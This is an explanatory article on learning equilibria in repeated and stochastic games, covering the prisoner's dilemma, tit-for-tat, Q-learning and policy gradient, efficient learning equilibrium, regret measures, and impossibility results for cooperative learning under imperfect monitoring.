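# Learning equilibria in repeated stochastic games: learning algorithms that cooperate and resist selfish learners

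## Repeated games, selfish learners and tit-for-tat

Game theory studies decisions whose outcomes depend on the choices of several parties, called players. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Both apply when several learning programs share an environment, because each program's reward then depends on what the others are learning. A learning equilibrium is a set of learning algorithms, one per player, such that no player gains by switching to another algorithm, whichever game in a given class they face. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) proposed it as a standard for designers of artificial agents, who have no reason to expect other designers to choose the same algorithm. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) presented an algorithm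 that is meant to reach such an equilibrium while cooperating with copies of itself. Both works draw on older theory about repeated games, most of which can be illustrated with one small example.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs that Jacq and colleagues use, with player 1's payoff first in each cell. You can read each payoff as years in prison, written as a negative number.

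| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so in a single play, a player who cares only about its own payoff defects whatever the other does. Two such players get −2 each, although both would get −1 if they cooperated.

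If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 2q − p − 2. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Mutual defection is this game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. Strategies may involve chance, and some games have no equilibrium without it. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses to an opponent who notices the pattern, so in equilibrium both players choose each move at random with probability one third.

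A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold its payoff down, so they cannot punish it below that level. In the dilemma, player 1's best reply is always to defect (p = 0), which gives it 2q − 2. The opponent can reduce this to −2 by never cooperating (q = 0), but no lower, so player 1's minimax payoff is −2, the same as its payoff from mutual defection. In rock-paper-scissors the minimax payoff is 0, which is also what both players get on average when they play well, so an opponent cannot punish a player more harshly than by playing well.

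### Repetition and tit-for-tat

In the repeated game, the same two players meet for infinitely many rounds, and each sees what the other did. A strategy can then depend on the whole history of play. The usual score in the literature on learning equilibria is the long-run average payoff, which is the limit of the expected average over the first T rounds as T grows (or the lower limit, if the average never settles). A gain made in only finitely many rounds does not change this score. Economists more often discount, multiplying a payoff t rounds ahead by γ to the power t for some γ below 1, so that early gains still count.

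Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for this setting. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did in the round before. Against tit-for-tat, the opponent's next move is simply one's own last move, and this leaves few options to check:

- Cooperating throughout earns −1 per round.
- Defecting throughout earns 0 once and −2 ever after, an average of −2.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 0, −3, 0, −3 and so on, an average of −1.5.

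Any other pattern of play is, in the long run, a blend of these three cycles, so nothing averages better than −1. For example, defecting once and then cooperating again earns 0 and then −3, while steady cooperation would have earned −1 both times. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, at −1 each. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at −2 each, just as they are when the game is played only once.

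With discounting, tit-for-tat deters defection only when future payoffs carry enough weight. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, runs the same three checks for a dilemma that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to its victim. Against tit-for-tat, permanent defection beats cooperation only when the discount factor γ is below 1/2, but alternating between defection and cooperation beats constant cooperation whenever γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81 in total and cooperating 7.5. Grim trigger, a strategy that answers one defection by defecting forever, deters defection when γ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat needs a higher γ because its punishment lasts only one round. In games with other payoffs, the length of punishment has to be calculated separately.

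Garrido-Merchán points out that players whose strategies ignore the past can sustain only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while tit-for-tat needs only one bit of memory.

The reasoning behind tit-for-tat applies well beyond this game. According to the folk theorem, a repeated game has an equilibrium with a given average payoff for each player if some joint plan of play produces those averages, possibly by alternating between outcomes, and every player gets more than its minimax payoff. In the equilibrium that the proof constructs, the players follow the plan, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff for long enough to wipe out the gain. Since everyone can foresee this, nobody departs and the punishment is never carried out.

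In the dilemma, the theorem covers the outcome in which both players cooperate and average −1 each, but it also covers lopsided ones. If both players cooperate in three rounds out of every five, and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the other two, player 1 averages −0.6 and player 2 averages −1.8. This arrangement can hold because −1.8 is still better for player 2 than the −2 it would get under punishment. The theorem gives no basis for choosing between this outcome and the fair one, so we learn very little about how well two learners did from knowing that they reached an equilibrium of a repeated dilemma. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives this gap in the theorem as a reason for studying how players learn.

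### Games with changing states

A two-by-two table leaves out most of what makes real interactions hard, such as position, timing and resources that run out. A stochastic game, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, can include these. It has a set of states and a set of actions for each player. In state s, all players act at once, and their choices form a joint action a. The reward function rᵢ(s, a) gives player i's reward, and the transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state is an ordinary matrix game like the dilemma above.

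In a repeated stochastic game, the players play a stochastic game to its end, return to the start and play again, without limit. Each complete play is a stage. A player's return is the reward it collects during a stage, and each player tries to maximise its average return per stage. In the dilemma, a stage is a single round.

Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, designed a version of the prisoner's dilemma on a small grid. Two players occupy different cells, and at each step each moves one cell in any of the four directions or stands still. Moving reduces a player's payoff by 1, and standing still leaves it unchanged. A shared goal in the centre is two steps from each player, and each player also has a private goal three steps away on its own side. Reaching a goal adds 100 to a player's payoff, and the stage ends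 as soon as either player reaches one. If both players try to enter the same cell, a coin flip decides who gets in. The stage also has a 5% chance of ending after each step.

If both players head for the centre, each has an even chance of winning the race, and they average 46.5 per stage. If both head for their own sides, they arrive together and both collect. But a player does better by heading for the centre whichever way the opponent goes, so the race to the centre corresponds to mutual defection. The best fair arrangement that Munoz de Cote and Littman found earns each player 88.8. One player walks up to the centre goal and waits beside it until the other is about to reach its private goal, so that they score at the same moment. The players swap roles from stage to stage. Munoz de Cote and Littman had expected their algorithm to send both players to the sides, but this arrangement is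 slightly better because waiting saves a move.

Both dilemmas are symmetric games, which means that whatever strategies the players use, reassigning those strategies among them in any way reassigns their average returns in the same way. Players can still receive different payoffs in the same outcome. For example, when one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3, and swapping their actions swaps these payoffs. Jacq and colleagues give the example of an island whose resources are equally accessible to everyone. Any repeated stochastic game is symmetric if all players have the same reward function and are subject to the same transition rule.

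A game can be a dilemma for both players without being symmetric. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, tested a game in which mutual cooperation gave one player 3 and the other 7, while mutual defection gave them 1 and −2 respectively. Both had an incentive to defect, but moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection lost the first player 2 and the second 9.

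### Two ways of learning from reward

A player that doesn't know a game's payoffs has to learn from experience which actions give high rewards. The two standard methods for this are Q-learning and policy gradient.

Q-learning keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a of its own. The number estimates the return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, on receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner corrects its estimate:

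Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between what just happened and what the learner predicted, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference the learner corrects. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally tries one at random to keep exploring. Suppose it plays the dilemma against an opponent who always defects, with α = 0.1, both estimates starting at 0 and no weight on the future. One defection moves the estimate for defecting to −0.2, and one cooperation moves the estimate for cooperating to −0.3. With more play, the estimates approach their true values of −2 and −3.

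Policy gradient adjusts the strategy directly, without a table of estimates. The strategy's parameters set the probability of each action, and the learner shifts them in the direction that raises its expected return. It estimates that direction from samples, making an action more likely when the return that followed was better than usual. In a single play of the dilemma, the learner's expected payoff is 2q − p − 2 by the formula above, where p is its own probability of cooperating. Any increase in p lowers that payoff by the same amount, whatever the opponent does, so p falls to 0. Constant experimentation does not lead to cooperation here either. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports that mutual defection is the only outcome of the one-shot game consistent with best replies at every rate of exploration.

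In their basic form, both methods treat the other players as part of the environment. This is valid as long as the other players keep their strategies fixed. When they are also learning, the environment changes, and Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge on the best strategy.

### Mutual defection and easy prey

A selfish learner, like both of these, adjusts its play only to raise its own reward. In the repeated dilemma, two selfish learners could in principle learn something like tit-for-tat and settle at −1 each. Such equilibria exist, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls them "notoriously hard to converge to" in this way. When Morri and colleagues paired two learners that used PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, in a dilemma where mutual cooperation was worth 6 in total, the pair finished at 2, the total for mutual defection. Large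 language models do no better under this kind of training, even though they have absorbed a great deal of human talk about fairness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families on the repeated dilemma, rewarding each model for its own score. All of them began by cooperating some of the time and drifted towards defection.

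This tendency has exceptions. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can converge to a cooperative strategy in self-play, where every player uses the same algorithm. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) found settings in which Q-learners that remember the previous round and never stop exploring spend more time on cooperative strategies than on defection. Whether this happens depends on the payoffs, the discount factor and the rates of learning and exploration, so it is unreliable in an unfamiliar game.

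One remedy is to have each algorithm maximise the total reward of all players, but selfish opponents can exploit such algorithms. Piche and colleagues tested this in a bargaining game in which two language models exchange messages and then divide ten coins, each worth 10 to one model and 1 to the other. Models trained on their own reward learned to ask for every coin and averaged 27.5 each. Models trained on the summed reward left the coins to whichever model valued them more and averaged 49.9 each, close to the maximum of 50. But when a model trained on the summed reward played a selfish one, it got 17.5 and its opponent got 50.6, so it did worse than if both models had been selfish.

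The selfish model earned 50.6, barely more than the 49.9 it would have earned by being generous too, and nearly all the effect of its selfishness was to harm the other side. The gain from defecting was larger in the dilemma that Morri and colleagues used, where an agent trained to value its opponent's return along with its own averaged 0.7 against a PPO learner's 3.7. Mutual cooperation would have given the PPO learner 3, so it had a clear reason to defect, and nothing in its opponent's behaviour discouraged it.

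Tit-for-tat avoids both failures in the two-by-two dilemma, since it cooperates with other tit-for-tat players and limits a persistent defector to a payoff of −2. But its designer has to know beforehand which action counts as defection. On the grid, no single move always counts as defection, because a step towards the centre may begin either a race or a cooperative wait beside the goal. A player that doesn't yet know where the goals are, or what rewards they give, cannot tell the two apart.

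## Defining equilibrium for learning algorithms

A designer who doesn't know which action counts as defection can still write an algorithm that learns the game from experience and plays accordingly. Until about 2002, most research on learning in games studied what happens when every player uses the same algorithm, and counted the algorithm as a success if play reached a Nash equilibrium. In a 2002 conference paper, Brafman and Tennenholtz asked whether a self-interested designer would choose that algorithm.

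Earlier game theorists had little reason to ask this. They mostly wanted to explain human behaviour, and if people with simple habits move towards equilibrium, economists can justify using equilibrium in their models. Since all the learners are people, it is reasonable to assume that they learn alike. This assumption fails for artificial agents built by different designers. In their longer 2004 article, Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the choice of algorithm as a move in a game between the designers. The algorithms themselves must therefore be in equilibrium, whatever behaviour they later settle into.

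### The condition

In the basic setting, two players with the same k actions repeatedly play a matrix game. Neither knows the payoffs at the start, but they have perfect monitoring, meaning that after each round both players see both actions and both payoffs. A learning algorithm is a rule that maps every possible history of these observations to probabilities for the next action. Mathematically, it is a strategy for a repeated game, except that the same rule must apply to a whole class of games.

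Write Uᵢ(M, π, ρ) for player i's long-run average payoff in game M when player 1 uses algorithm π and player 2 uses ρ. The pair (π, ρ) is a learning equilibrium for a class of games if, for every game M in the class and all alternative algorithms π′ and ρ′,

U₁(M, π′, ρ) ≤ U₁(M, π, ρ) and U₂(M, π, ρ′) ≤ U₂(M, π, ρ).

For a single game, this is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Requiring it for every game M is much stricter. The alternatives include rules that happen to suit M perfectly, such as one that ignores the history and always plays the best action in M. A deviator therefore gains nothing even if it knows the game from the outset and the others don't.

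Economists call this an ex post equilibrium, meaning that no player would want to change its strategy even after learning which game it is playing. The more common approach to uncertainty in economics, the Bayesian one, assumes that all players share a probability distribution over the possible games and requires only that no player can gain on average by deviating. A player might still want to deviate after learning which game it is playing, because a deviation that lowers its average payoff can raise its payoff in that game. Brafman and Tennenholtz also doubted that designers have such a distribution.

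*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) compares the condition to what we expect of a single learner such as Q-learning, which should do as well in any Markov decision process as an algorithm written for that process. With several players, the best behaviour depends on what the others do, so instead of requiring one algorithm to do best in every environment, we require the players' algorithms to be in equilibrium in every game.

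Their example has two games, A and B, which are the same prisoner's dilemma with the action names swapped. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. In game A, action b is cooperation and action a is defection, and in game B the names are reversed. A third action, n, gives both players 0 whatever the other does, except that in game A the row player gets 1 by playing b against n. Only the column player knows which game they are playing.

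Suppose both players start with a and then copy each other's last action. In game B this is tit-for-tat, and it earns them 5 each. In game A they defect against each other forever and earn 1 each. Either could do better by switching to b, because the other would copy it and both would get 5. The copying rule is an equilibrium in B but not in A, so it is not a learning equilibrium for the two games together.

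Under Ashlagi and colleagues' own rule, a player alternates between a and b, starting with a, as long as their payoffs alternate between 1 and 5. If the payoffs ever break that pattern, the player switches to n forever. Two players who follow the rule average 3 in either game. Any deviation changes the other player's payoff, so that player switches to n, and the deviator then averages at most 1 in game A and 0 in game B. The rule is therefore a learning equilibrium, but an inefficient one, because both players could have received 5 in every round.

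### Efficient learning equilibrium

A long-run average tells a designer nothing about how long the long run is. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore defined an efficient learning equilibrium, in which good results and the penalty for deviating both have to arrive reasonably soon. For any tolerance ε and any probability of failure δ, there must be a number of rounds T such that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

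- from round T onwards, each player's average payoff is at most ε below what it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game;
- if a player deviates in round l, then from round l + T onwards its average payoff is at most ε above what it would have had by complying.

The number of rounds T may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of actions k. With 30 actions, k³ is 27,000 rounds, while 2^k is over a billion. A deviation that gains for the first billion rounds and loses afterwards is hardly irrational, so Brafman and Tennenholtz made speed part of their idea of rationality.

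The tolerance ε is needed for games like rock-paper-scissors, where the minimax payoff equals the equilibrium payoff. A deviator loses nothing in these games, and the strongest possible guarantee is that it gains almost nothing.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such an equilibrium exists for all repeated matrix games with perfect monitoring. But the definition sets a low target for payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two algorithms can meet it by both defecting, which gives each −2. They therefore added a stronger version, the Pareto efficient learning equilibrium, in which the players' total payoff must come within ε of the highest total that any joint action gives. In some games, the joint action with the highest total gives one player less than its minimax payoff, and that player would refuse to take part without compensation, so the algorithms may pay each other. In the prisoner's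 dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total, and no payments are necessary because the game is symmetric.

### Extensions and variants

Jacq and colleagues carried the definition over to repeated stochastic games. Their learning algorithms map the record of all earlier stages to a strategy, which gives action probabilities for every state. A profile of algorithms A₁*, …, A_N* is a learning equilibrium for a set of games if each game g in the set has a stage T_g such that, for every player i and every alternative algorithm Aᵢ,

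E_{t>T_g} Rᵢ(Aᵢ(t), A*₋ᵢ(t)) ≤ E_{t>T_g} Rᵢ(Aᵢ*(t), A*₋ᵢ(t)).

Here Rᵢ is player i's return in a stage, E_{t>T_g} is the long-run average over all stages after T_g, and A*₋ᵢ denotes the algorithms of all players except i. The stage T_g may depend on the game but not on who deviates or how. It can be arbitrarily late, so it doesn't limit the time spent learning. It also doesn't affect the long-run average, so this is essentially the original condition with stages in place of rounds.

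Jacq and colleagues point out that a process is not a learning algorithm if it plays the Nash equilibrium of every game from the first stage, because it would need information about the game before observing anything. A rule like "always defect" qualifies because it plays the same way in every game.

Brafman and Tennenholtz had also extended their efficient version to stochastic games, but only with the highest total payoff as the target, because there was no general result that Nash equilibria exist in stochastic games scored by average reward. In a game with many states, the average reward of some strategies takes many steps to approach its long-run value. T may therefore also grow with the mixing time, the number of steps after which the average reward under the target strategies stays within ε of its long-run value.

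In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché separate two games that the earlier papers treat together. The base game is the environment in which the agents act. In the learning game, the agents' owners, called principals, each submit an algorithm at the same time, and the payoffs are the average rewards these algorithms then earn. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game. It is welfare-optimal if it also maximises a chosen measure of welfare, such as the sum of the payoffs or the payoff of the worst-off player.

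Their definition concerns a single base game and considers only deviations to algorithms in two given sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂. The smaller these sets are, the easier it is to be in equilibrium. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) similarly restricts deviations to other completely uncoupled algorithms, which use only their own past actions and payoffs.

All these conditions are pass or fail. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, wanted to measure how badly an algorithm fails. Their rationality ratio is the deviator's average payoff divided by what it would have earned by complying:

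s(A′, A) = U₁(A′, A) / U₁(A, A).

An algorithm is c-rational if this ratio never exceeds c in any game, whatever the deviator does. If c = 1, a player never gains by deviating, so two copies of the algorithm form a learning equilibrium.

The ratio makes sense only if all payoffs are positive, and its size depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If we add 4 to every payoff in the dilemma from the previous section, a deviator that always defects against an algorithm that always cooperates gets 4 instead of 3, a ratio of 1.33. Adding another 100 to every payoff lowers the ratio to 1.01 without changing the players' incentives. A ratio for one game therefore means little, but a proof that no bound on the ratio holds across all games is informative. Bajaj and colleagues proved this for fictitious play and regret matching, two of the best-known learning rules.

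| | Games | Deviations considered | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brafman and Tennenholtz | Every matrix game in a class | Any algorithm | Efficient version: target payoff and deterrence in polynomial time |
| Jacq and colleagues | Every stochastic game in a class | Any learning algorithm | None |
| Clifton and Riché | One stochastic game | Algorithms in given sets | Welfare-optimal version: highest welfare |
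| Bajaj and colleagues | All two-player matrix games with positive payoffs | Any algorithm | Gain limited to a factor c |

### Convergence and best responses

A player using fictitious play counts how often its opponent has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. In many games, two such players converge to a Nash equilibrium. One of them is a game from the proof by Bajaj and colleagues, with their free payoffs set here to 100 and 101:

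| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| Row 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 101 | 9, 100 |

Two players who both use fictitious play settle on row 1 and column 1, where the column player gets 10. If the column player instead chooses column 3 in every round, the row player's best reply is row 2, which gives it 9 instead of 8, and the column player gets 100. Replacing 100 and 101 with larger numbers can make the column player's gain arbitrarily large.

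An algorithm can converge to a Nash equilibrium in self-play and still give each player a strong reason to abandon the algorithm. The equilibrium only rules out gains from changing one's action while the opponent's action stays fixed, but a learning opponent changes its action in response. In this example the row player benefits too, earning 9 instead of 6, so an algorithm can be exploitable, meaning that a player gains by not adopting it, without anyone being worse off.

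In 2001, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed that a good learner should settle on a fixed strategy and should learn the best reply to any opponent that settles on one. Brafman and Tennenholtz objected that this leaves out speed. They also objected that whether a learner settles depends on its opponent, so the first requirement is well defined only in self-play. The example above shows a more basic problem. The deviator that always plays column 3 is a fixed opponent of the kind the criterion covers, and it profits because the row player learns the best reply to it.

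### Low regret

Another popular standard is low regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret after n rounds as the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight, minus the learner's own average payoff. The calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed. Simple algorithms can make regret approach zero as the number of rounds grows, against any sequence of moves. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, one standard method keeps expected regret below 0.017 per round.

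Regret matching plays each action with a probability proportional to how much better that action would have done on average. In another example from Bajaj and colleagues, again with numbers filled in, the row player can profit from an opponent that learns this way:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 50, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Row 2 | 51, 1 | 5, 5 |

If both players use regret matching, each ends up with 5. If the row player instead always plays row 1, which is worse for it whichever column the other player chooses, the column player learns to play column 1. The row player then gets 50 and the column player gets 2.

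In the prisoner's dilemma, low regret also rules out cooperation. Each act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1, so its regret per round equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated, and an algorithm whose regret per round approaches zero has to defect nearly always. Two tit-for-tat players have a regret of 1 per round, the highest possible, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have cooperated anyway, when it would actually have responded to a defection by defecting. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) makes the same point with other payoffs, for which mutual tit-for-tat has a regret of 0.4 per round.

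Brafman and Tennenholtz gave a starker example. In their dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays −5 each, and a lone defector gains 10 while the other player loses 10. The learner faces one of two adversaries and doesn't know which. One repeats the learner's opening move forever, and the other plays the opposite move forever. From then on, defecting is always the better reply, so the learner will average 10 if its opening move made the adversary cooperate and −5 if it made the adversary defect. The opening move therefore makes a difference of 15 per round, but the learner can't know which move is right.

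A learner that always defects has zero regret against both adversaries, although against the imitator it gets −5 when it could have got 10. Since no algorithm can guarantee the best achievable result against every opponent, a designer needs a weaker goal. Learning equilibrium requires each algorithm to be a best reply only to the algorithms that the other players are using.

One way to fix the regret measure is to account for the opponent's reactions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what the best fixed policy would have earned once the opponent had responded to it. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation has zero policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) shows that in some settings, any play with low regret by one measure must have high regret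 by the other. This happens against tit-for-tat, where low ordinary regret requires constant defection and low policy regret requires constant cooperation.

This repair works only if opponents eventually forget the learner's past behavior. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret* assumes that the adversary reacts only to the learner's last m policies, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz's adversaries remember the opening move forever. Policy regret also measures only how well one player adapts to a given opponent, so it doesn't show whether that opponent would do better with another algorithm.

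*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) examines whether two algorithms with no swap regret, a stronger form of low regret, can be in equilibrium. An algorithm has no swap regret if it could not have gained noticeably by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it occurred, for example every "rock" with "paper". The paper considers a metagame in which two players publicly commit to algorithms before playing a known game many times. It proves that for almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), no pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is in equilibrium in the metagame. At least one player gains substantially by committing to a fixed strategy and letting the other learn to respond to it. Zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors are an exception.

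The prisoner's dilemma has a pure Nash equilibrium, and it passes their test for stability. Nothing earns more than defecting against an opponent that has learned to defect, so a pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable, with a payoff of −2 each. An equilibrium among learning algorithms therefore need not be cooperative. A designer who wants equilibrium and cooperation has to require both, as in the Pareto version or Clifton and Riché's welfare-optimal version.

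### What the definition leaves open

The condition compares a deviator's payoff with what the same player would have earned by complying, not with the other players' payoffs, so a deviator may well earn more than they do. Suppose a player in the dilemma uses tit-for-tat but forgives each defection with probability 1/4. A player who defects against it gains 1 at once and loses 1.5 on average in the next round, so constant cooperation is the best reply, and two such forgiving players are in equilibrium, earning −1 each. A constant defector averages −1.5 against this player, which is less than the −1 it would get by cooperating but more than the forgiving player's average of −2.25. Punishing can also lower the punisher's own payoff. When Clifton and Riché paired their cooperative algorithm with a naive selfish learner, the algorithm punished the learner effectively but received low payoffs itself.

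Losses during learning don't count either, unless the definition includes a time limit. Under a long-run average, an algorithm could perform terribly for the first million stages and still be part of a learning equilibrium. Brafman and Tennenholtz's polynomial bound limits how long this can last, while Jacq and colleagues put no bound on T_g.

The definition also covers only deviations by a single player. With three or more players, two of them might gain by deviating together even if neither could gain by deviating alone. Jacq and colleagues assume that no group does this, and suggest as future work that the other players could treat such a group as a single opponent and punish it for longer. Bajaj and colleagues also leave collusion to future work.

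A learning equilibrium can also stop being one after a mistake. In Ashlagi and colleagues' example with games A and B, suppose that both players play n by mistake in the first round. Their payoffs no longer fit the pattern, so each keeps playing n forever and gets 0. In game A, the row player would then do better by abandoning the rule and playing b, which would give it 1 per round. Ashlagi and colleagues call a learning equilibrium robust if it remains one after any finite number of rounds, however the players behaved in them, so the rule in this example is not robust.

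A class of games usually has many learning equilibria. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game can serve as the basis for an efficient learning equilibrium, so their algorithms need a shared rule for selecting among them. If two designers choose algorithms from different equilibria, a good result is not guaranteed, and each algorithm may treat the other's normal behaviour as a defection. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest a mediator who recommends algorithms but cannot enforce them. Clifton and Riché suggest that the principals agree on a measure of welfare before they deploy their agents. Even with such coordination, the equilibrium condition allows an alternative algorithm to do equally well, as unconditional cooperation does against tit-for-tat. This matters when a whole population of players is choosing algorithms.

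## When no cooperative learning equilibrium exists

Whether a learning equilibrium exists depends on the class of games and on what the players can observe. Brafman and Tennenholtz's existence proof assumes perfect monitoring, which requires each player to see the other's payoffs. But a firm can often see a competitor's advertising without knowing how much profit it brings in.

Two weaker forms of monitoring matter here. Under imperfect monitoring, a player sees both players' actions but only its own payoff. Under strict imperfect monitoring, it sees only its own action and payoff, so its algorithm has to be completely uncoupled.

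### Two games that look alike to one player

Brafman and Tennenholtz used two small games to show that an efficient learning equilibrium need not exist under imperfect monitoring. In both games, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column.

| | G1, column 1 | G1, column 2 | G2, column 1 | G2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

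Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell from them which game it is playing. In G1, column 2 is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, and row 2 is the best reply to it, so the only Nash equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 500. In G2, column 1 is always better for player 2, and row 1 is the best reply, so the only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and player 2 a payoff of 9.

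Suppose an efficient learning equilibrium exists. Each player must then average close to its Nash payoff in both games. In G1, player 2 can average nearly 500 only if almost every round ends in row 2 and column 2, because no other outcome gives it more than 100. In G2, player 1 can average nearly 6 only if almost every round ends in row 1 and column 1.

Now suppose the game is G2 and player 2 follows its algorithm as if the game were G1. After each round, it ignores its real payoff and gives the algorithm the payoff that G1 would have produced. Player 1 sees what it would see in G1, so it responds as it would there, and play settles on row 2 and column 2. Player 2 gets 10 instead of the 9 it would get by complying, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 6. Player 2 therefore gains by deviating, which contradicts the assumption that the algorithms are in equilibrium.

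Player 1 can't protect itself by refusing to play row 2. If the game really were G1, an honest player 2 would then get at most 100 instead of 500, and the algorithms would miss their target in that game.

The proof rules out only learning equilibria that give both players good payoffs. These two games still have a learning equilibrium in which player 2 always plays column 2. Player 1 plays row 2, but switches to row 1 forever if player 2 ever plays column 1. After such a switch, player 2 gets at most 100 in G1 and 9 in G2, so it prefers to keep to column 2. But in this equilibrium player 1 gets only 1 in either game, its minimax payoff.

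Brafman and Tennenholtz state that the same problem arises when the target is the highest total payoff, even if the players can pay each other. Both negative results also apply to stochastic games, because matrix games are a special case of them. Using their rationality ratio, Bajaj and colleagues similarly found that some games without perfect monitoring have no algorithm that limits a deviator's gain to a fixed factor.

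### Distorting one's own payoffs

Completely uncoupled algorithms appeal to engineers because they need little information. One example in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* is a wind farm, where the front turbines weaken the wind for those behind them. The operator wants the highest total power but has no accurate model of how the turbines affect each other, and so would like each turbine to adjust itself using only its own past settings and output.

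The paper examines an algorithm of this kind, which Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao published in 2014. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its action, apart from rare experiments, and usually becomes discontent if its payoff changes. A discontent player chooses an action at random. After receiving payoff u, it has probability ε^(1−u) of becoming content with that action, where ε is a small number. Two discontent players therefore both become content in the same round with probability ε^(2−u₁−u₂), which is highest when their total payoff is highest.

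In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0. With ε = 0.01, two discontent players who both cooperate become content together with probability 0.01. The probability is about 0.004 if only one defects and 0.0006 if both do. As ε approaches 0, the players spend nearly all their time cooperating.

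The guarantee holds in every interdependent game, one in which any group of players can change the payoff of someone outside the group by changing its own actions. But it assumes that everyone uses the algorithm. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* proves that no completely uncoupled algorithm can both reach the highest total payoff in every interdependent game and ensure that no player gains by switching to another completely uncoupled algorithm.

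The proof uses the dilemma above. Let F be any completely uncoupled algorithm that reaches the highest total in every interdependent game when all players use it. Player 1 deviates by running F on distorted payoffs. It replaces 0.2 with 0.01, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.9, and leaves 0 unchanged. Player 2 runs F on its true payoffs.

| | Real payoffs | Payoffs that F receives | Total of the payoffs that F receives |
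|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02, 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Only player 1 defects | 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0.90 |
| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.01, 0.2 | 0.21 |

Since F uses only a player's own actions and payoffs, play proceeds exactly as if both players were using F honestly in a game with the distorted payoffs. That game is still interdependent, because the distortion never makes two different payoffs equal. F must therefore lead the players to the outcome with the highest total payoff in that game, 0.90, where player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 1's true payoff there is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it had complied.

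The argument doesn't depend on how F works, and the deviator doesn't need to know how it works. Cruder deviations can fail. For example, a player that always defects against the algorithm with moods teaches it to defect and ends up with 0.2. The distortion succeeds because player 1 still responds to player 2 as a cooperative learner would respond to a player who cares enormously about getting 0.8.

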